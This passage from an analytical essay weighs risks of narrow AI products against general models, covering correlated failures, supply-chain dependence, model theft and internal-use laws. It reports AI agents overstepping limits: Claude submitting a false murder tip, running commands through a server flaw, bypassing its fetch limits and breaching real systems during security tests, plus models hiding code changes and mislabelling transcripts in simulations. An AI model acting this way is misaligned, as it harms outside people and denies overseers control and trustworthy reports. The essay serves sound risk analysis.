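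Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar with 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. The failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted number, where a reviewer would most want a second opinion. Several of the models were old or small, but newer ones may not fail more independently, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, even when different companies built them.

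A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Chen looked for cases in which every model fails. All 67 models in his main test, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), though some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same ten wrong, so lucky guesses had probably hidden a weakness the models share. Building a product is much more like answering without options.

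Buying from different companies may reduce shared faults less than hoped. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

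For rare faults, mixing might help more. If two products each have a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their faults, then

P(both faulty) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 1%, the overlap is 0.37% for a correlation of 0.36 and 0.27% for a correlation of 0.26, a reduction of about a quarter. With no correlation, it would be 0.01%, so nearly all the overlap comes from the correlation when p is this small. The models in the study erred so often that chance alone caused about half of their overlap. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on test questions apply to serious product faults.

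Sharing a product also has advantages. One repair fixes every copy, and reviewers can examine one design thoroughly instead of ten superficially. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) caution against condemning the use of a single algorithm just because planting a single crop is risky. They mainly discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where people worry that one algorithm might shut the same person out everywhere. Their doubts are less persuasive for a fault that stops every copy at once.

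### Narrow products in combination

Products can also fail together because they are connected. Suppose the hospital has one program that summarises incoming email, another that adds the summaries to patient records, and a third that orders tests based on the records. A stranger's email could then cause a patient to have a scan, even though no single program can both read incoming email and order tests.

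If one product's output is another's input, the first can affect whatever the second can change, and so on down the chain. An engineer who listed each product's permissions separately would miss these indirect effects. Ten products have 90 possible one-way connections, and each new product adds more. Similarly, the login program let xz Utils affect more than anyone would expect of a compression tool.

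Products built on the same model can also affect one another without being directly connected. One investment fund's program hardly moves the price when it sells shares after bad news, but if a thousand funds use similar programs, they may all sell at once and cause the crash each fund was trying to avoid. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, argues that similar behaviour across many capable agents creates a risk that investors can't remove by spreading their money. Testing one agent would not reveal this risk, because the agent may behave sensibly on its own.

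*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. In its models, backups, monitoring and the ability to undo actions reduce the risks specific to each agent, but only structural changes reduce the risk all agents share. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from real markets.

### Permissions, staged release and rollback

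The usual precautions each reduce a different term in the formula. Limited permissions reduce the harm per copy. If the scan sorter can change only the order of the reading list, a fault in it cannot alter a diagnosis or delete a record. Software outside the sorter has to enforce this limit, because a limit built into a faulty product may fail too.

Some narrow tasks need broad permissions, however. CrowdStrike runs part of Falcon in the Windows kernel so it can see what other programs are doing and catch attacks that begin while the computer starts. The company says it will move functions out of the kernel as Windows makes that possible, but that much work remains.

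Staged release reduces the number of copies a fault affects. The supplier might send an update to two hospitals on the first day, 20 on the second and all 200 on the third. If staff notice a fault within a day, it will have affected 600 scans instead of 60,000. CrowdStrike now releases its small files this way and lets customers decide when to install them. Staged release also delays updates, which matters more for a security product that must keep up with attackers than for a scan sorter.

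Staging works only for faults that appear early. A backdoor set to activate on a certain date could pass every stage and then affect all the hospitals on the same morning. Freund found the xz backdoor because it happened to slow down logins, and a better-made one might not have.

Rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, shortens the time until repair, but only if it still works after the product fails. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file centrally, but someone had to repair many of the crashed computers in person. The hospital can recover more easily, because radiologists can go back to reading scans in order of arrival if somebody has kept that list. Rollback can't undo the harm to a patient who has already waited too long. It also requires a sound earlier version, which users of Dual_EC_DRBG didn't have because the weakness was in the standard itself.

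### Narrow tasks that are dangerous in themselves

All these precautions are based on the assumption that the product is safe when it works. The program that Ron's agents wrote takes in radar readings and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Its task is very narrow, and someone could feasibly prove mathematically that it follows its specification. But the proof wouldn't establish whether anyone should connect the program to a missile, or whether the people who set its thresholds chose them well.

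Security-testing programs are a more everyday example. They look for ways into a network so that its owner can close them, but an attacker can use the same programs to break in. In late September and early October 2026, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used a free security-testing tool that runs on a DeepSeek model (joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), and the tool evidently worked as designed.

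Fixing faults in such products makes matters worse, because it also makes them more reliable for attackers. Staged release helps little once the parameters are public, since nobody can recall the copies. The developer has to decide whether to build the product at all and who should have it. A small specialised model could be harder to control than a general one, because it is easier to copy and can run on ordinary computers.

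### Dependence on one supplier's models

Governments have begun to worry about common faults in AI models, though mostly when the models come from a rival country. A joint report appeared on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation by two US House committees. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

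The chairs compare Chinese AI models to equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small telephone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs expect removing Chinese models would also take years and cost billions.

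Models could be harder to find than equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Spending records don't help much. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, but neither has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

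A downloaded model is safer than Falcon in one respect, because its developer can't break every customer's system with a single bad update. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and those copies change only when Airbnb changes them. The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But any hidden function already in the model remains, and can spread to products whose buyers have never heard of Qwen. The chairs warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Public evidence for this includes CrowdStrike's disputed finding about DeepSeek-R1.

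DoorDash estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If that model turned out to have a serious fault, DoorDash would have to live with the fault, work around it or switch off the system until the model was replaced. The same would be true of an American model. The report's most relevant recommendation is "Know What Is Running", since a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has.

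The report is also political. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says in its title that China wants US companies "Addicted to Chinese AI Models". *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven and expect it to raise costs for American companies and consumers.

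The chairs want the United States to develop open models. That would address their concern about Beijing's influence, but if every company moved from Qwen to the same American model, a fault in that model would still affect them all. Having several competing American models would reduce that risk, though probably not in proportion to the number of suppliers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

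## What risk stays with the general model itself?

A company that releases only narrow products still has to run the general model that builds them. To build the hospital's scan sorter, the model has to write and run code, use a lot of computing power, read patients' scans and perhaps download software from the internet. Its task, abilities and reach are all broad, even though the sorter is narrow.

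Keeping the model in-house removes some risks. If outsiders can't send it requests, they can't use it to help commit a crime or train competing models on its answers. But the company's staff and automated systems still use it all day, sometimes without the safeguards a customer's version would have.

### What staying in-house leaves open

The model may do harm through its own actions. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) uses the term "sabotage risk" for autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of this kind, but it now has much stronger models. Its argument also excluded cases where deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central role, and that exclusion would cover most theft and misuse.

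A general model can be stolen because it is a set of files, and those files are just as valuable to a thief if the company sells only scan sorters. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about nine days, which gives staff more time to notice. A successful thief gets all the model's abilities and can use them without the filters around the model. Anthropic introduced new security measures when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Claude 4 You*, by thezvi, quotes the announcement as saying that they "make it harder to steal model weights", but they don't make theft impossible.

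Insiders, including the executives who worry Banerjee and Aarne, don't have to steal the model to misuse it. Releasing only narrow products may make this problem worse, because it widens the gap between what people inside and outside the company can do. If managers have a general model for planning, research and hacking while everyone else has tools for sorting scans, outsiders will find it hard to keep up with them or hold them to account. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre warns that very powerful AI could concentrate power in a few large companies or in governments. Drexler thought that controlling the choices of advanced AI systems was relatively manageable, but that it didn't settle how people might use them.

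Finally, the general model influences its successors because it already writes code, prepares data and grades results for them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes simulated cases in which models protected another model, tried to shape an evaluation, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Simulations can't show how often this happens in real work. But a wrong label in training or evaluation data could change what the next model learns or whether anyone notices a fault in it. That model would then build the next generation of products.

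### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Some of these concerns have already materialised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was meant to require payment or a token, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

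The best-documented case involved a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that on 18 July the model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the site's form as if it were someone who might have information about a case.

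The police found that the site had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. They saw no sign of a breach of their systems. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than others it had disclosed earlier. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, instead of stopping. The company shut down the process that produced the false tip, began changing Claude's training, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also notified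 the agencies and briefed the White House. (The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic mentions only the briefing.)

The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said their own safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the incident less serious. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) criticised Anthropic for knowing too little about what its software was doing at the time. The company found the problems only in a review that began in July, and it concedes that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

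The false tip took very little skill. It was possible because Claude could reach a public website and nobody was watching closely enough. It would have happened even if Anthropic sold only scan sorters, because it came from an internal process, not a product. Turning off internet access is sensible for the same reason as limiting the sorter's permissions, but a ban on internet access during evaluations doesn't restrict agents that do other work inside the company.

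Persistence could also affect the products. If the scan sorter keeps failing a test, a persistent general developer might get around the test instead of reporting that it can't do the job, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Roesner and Kohno's early runs.

### More serious incidents in security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and worse cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

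Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. It missed one from January, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The second search was much more thorough, but it still depended on one Claude model recognising misbehaviour by another.

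Anthropic points out that Claude tried only to solve the exercise, did not hide its actions, and in some cases tried to stop. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The least reassuring result came from a follow-up experiment in which researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

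Mythos 5 also exceeded the scope of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, its actions outside that scope affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The usual safeguards against hacking were off in that test, as they were in the four incidents.

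OpenAI has this problem too. One of its agents broke out of a security test and breached systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, and in September the company disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed or paused some training and releases, but according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), "neither is stopping".

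Claude seems to have pursued its assigned tasks too far in these cases, none of which is evidence of a secret aim. That explanation is less frightening than a secret aim, but the fault is also more ordinary and could appear in almost any work the company assigns to the model.

### Whether to build the general system at all

Drexler and Aguirre both want products that people can control, but they disagree about what may exist behind those products.

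Drexler accepted very broad capability in development and relied on keeping it separate from the products, so that "stable systems build stable systems". He expected that people could guide and monitor research from outside its fastest loop, so oversight wouldn't have to slow the research down. He also doubted that anyone could keep advanced AI "boxed", since the ability to do AI research would spread widely. A ban would then mostly restrain people who obey it, and using the new capabilities to build defences would be better.

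He argued that risky AI can help develop safe AI. Once a development process has worked, people can repeat it with variations and select compact systems, which leave out problematic information and abilities. But a small hidden function could survive that selection.

The drawback of Drexler's approach is that it relies heavily on the boundary around development. The incidents of 2026 show that this boundary can fail, and companies now keep general models behind it. Drexler himself titled one part of his report "CAIS affordances mitigate but do not solve AGI-control problems", where CAIS is his name for the services model.

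In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues against building a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous. He would allow passive question-answering systems, general systems at human level, and combinations of parts that people can monitor. His strongest argument is that if humanity waits until it can build the riskier system safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe caused by rushing can't be undone.

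The argument depends on how much safer waiting would make things. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if companies build the system now, q the chance if everyone waits T years, L the loss in a catastrophe and b the benefit given up in each year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

(p − q)L > bT.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do as much harm as 1,000 years of benefits would do good, and that waiting would reduce its chance from 6% to 1%. Then it would be worth waiting up to 50 years. But if one company waits while its rivals go ahead, the chance of catastrophe barely falls, and that company still gives up the benefits. This is why Aguirre wants limits that apply to everyone. He thinks that even the winner of a race between the United States and China would lose control to the system it had built.

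His approach also has drawbacks. People who die waiting for a delayed cure get no share of the later benefits. Governments would have to enforce the limits across companies and countries. The limits would be harder to introduce now than when he proposed them, because companies would have to give up general models that they already rely on every day to work for long periods without supervision.

The disagreement would matter less if a collection of bounded tools could build the scan sorter as well as a general model can. Aguirre's monitored combinations closely resemble Drexler's services, and both men could accept such a collection as the developer. So far, companies have mostly found it easier to use one general model for the whole job.

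### The market for general agents

Even if a company wanted to sell only narrow products, its customers might prefer broader ones. Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps (PYMNTS, *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026). Three weeks later OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots. At first only subscribers who pay $100 a month could use them, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to those who pay $20 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

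Depending on which accounts the user connects, Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request each time. Each has its own cloud computer. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both companies' agents can use people's email, logins and calendars. These agents are nearly the opposite of the scan sorter, since their task, abilities and reach are all broad.

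General agents are appealing because one product can do many small jobs. OpenAI tests its agents on jobs such as booking a class, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Each job is far too small to justify the cost of a specialised model, and few people would want to manage a separate product for each. A general agent also becomes more useful with every account the user connects.

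Cost limits the use of general agents to some extent. A month before the wider release, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business called the features "compute-heavy" and said they needed a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models. One of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Drexler expected cost to favour specialised models, but here it has led OpenAI to use smaller general ones.

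Safety concerns have affected particular models more than particular types of product. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over such concerns and, less than a day later, launched Dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The company also needs the income, as Forlini cites reports that it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise another $20 billion.

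Drexler's prediction was about strategic decisions. He thought competition would give people little reason to hand those to AI, because quality matters more than speed in strategy, and a system that could make an excellent decision could just as well suggest it to a person. Letting an agent order groceries doesn't contradict that prediction. But a company that gets used to letting an agent handle its email and purchases may find it natural to let the agent choose its suppliers too.

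Hospitals may keep buying narrow products because they are responsible for patients' safety and can test a bounded task more easily. In consumer software, a company that refuses to sell general agents will probably lose customers to competitors that sell them. A company's voluntary promise to sell only narrow products is therefore unlikely to last without rules that also bind its competitors.

### Laws on internal use

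Most rules about AI products apply when a company sells something, so they can miss a model that the company uses only internally. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is an exception because it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they release them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

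The law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the false murder tip would probably not have counted as one, because it injured nobody and Claude did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about as much cash as OpenAI burns every 12 minutes at the rate reported for this year.

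SB 53 also faces political opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so any lasting change would have to come from the courts or Congress. Also in December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could plausibly argue either way about whether this exclusion applies to the general model that built the scan sorter. The model never leaves the company and is not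 part of the sorter, but the company could not have made the sorter without it.

For models that the Act does cover, the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to protect the model's parameters against theft, including by insiders. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

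These laws are closer to Drexler's position than to Aguirre's. They require companies to assess, secure and report on their general models, but they don't limit how capable or autonomous a model inside a company may be.
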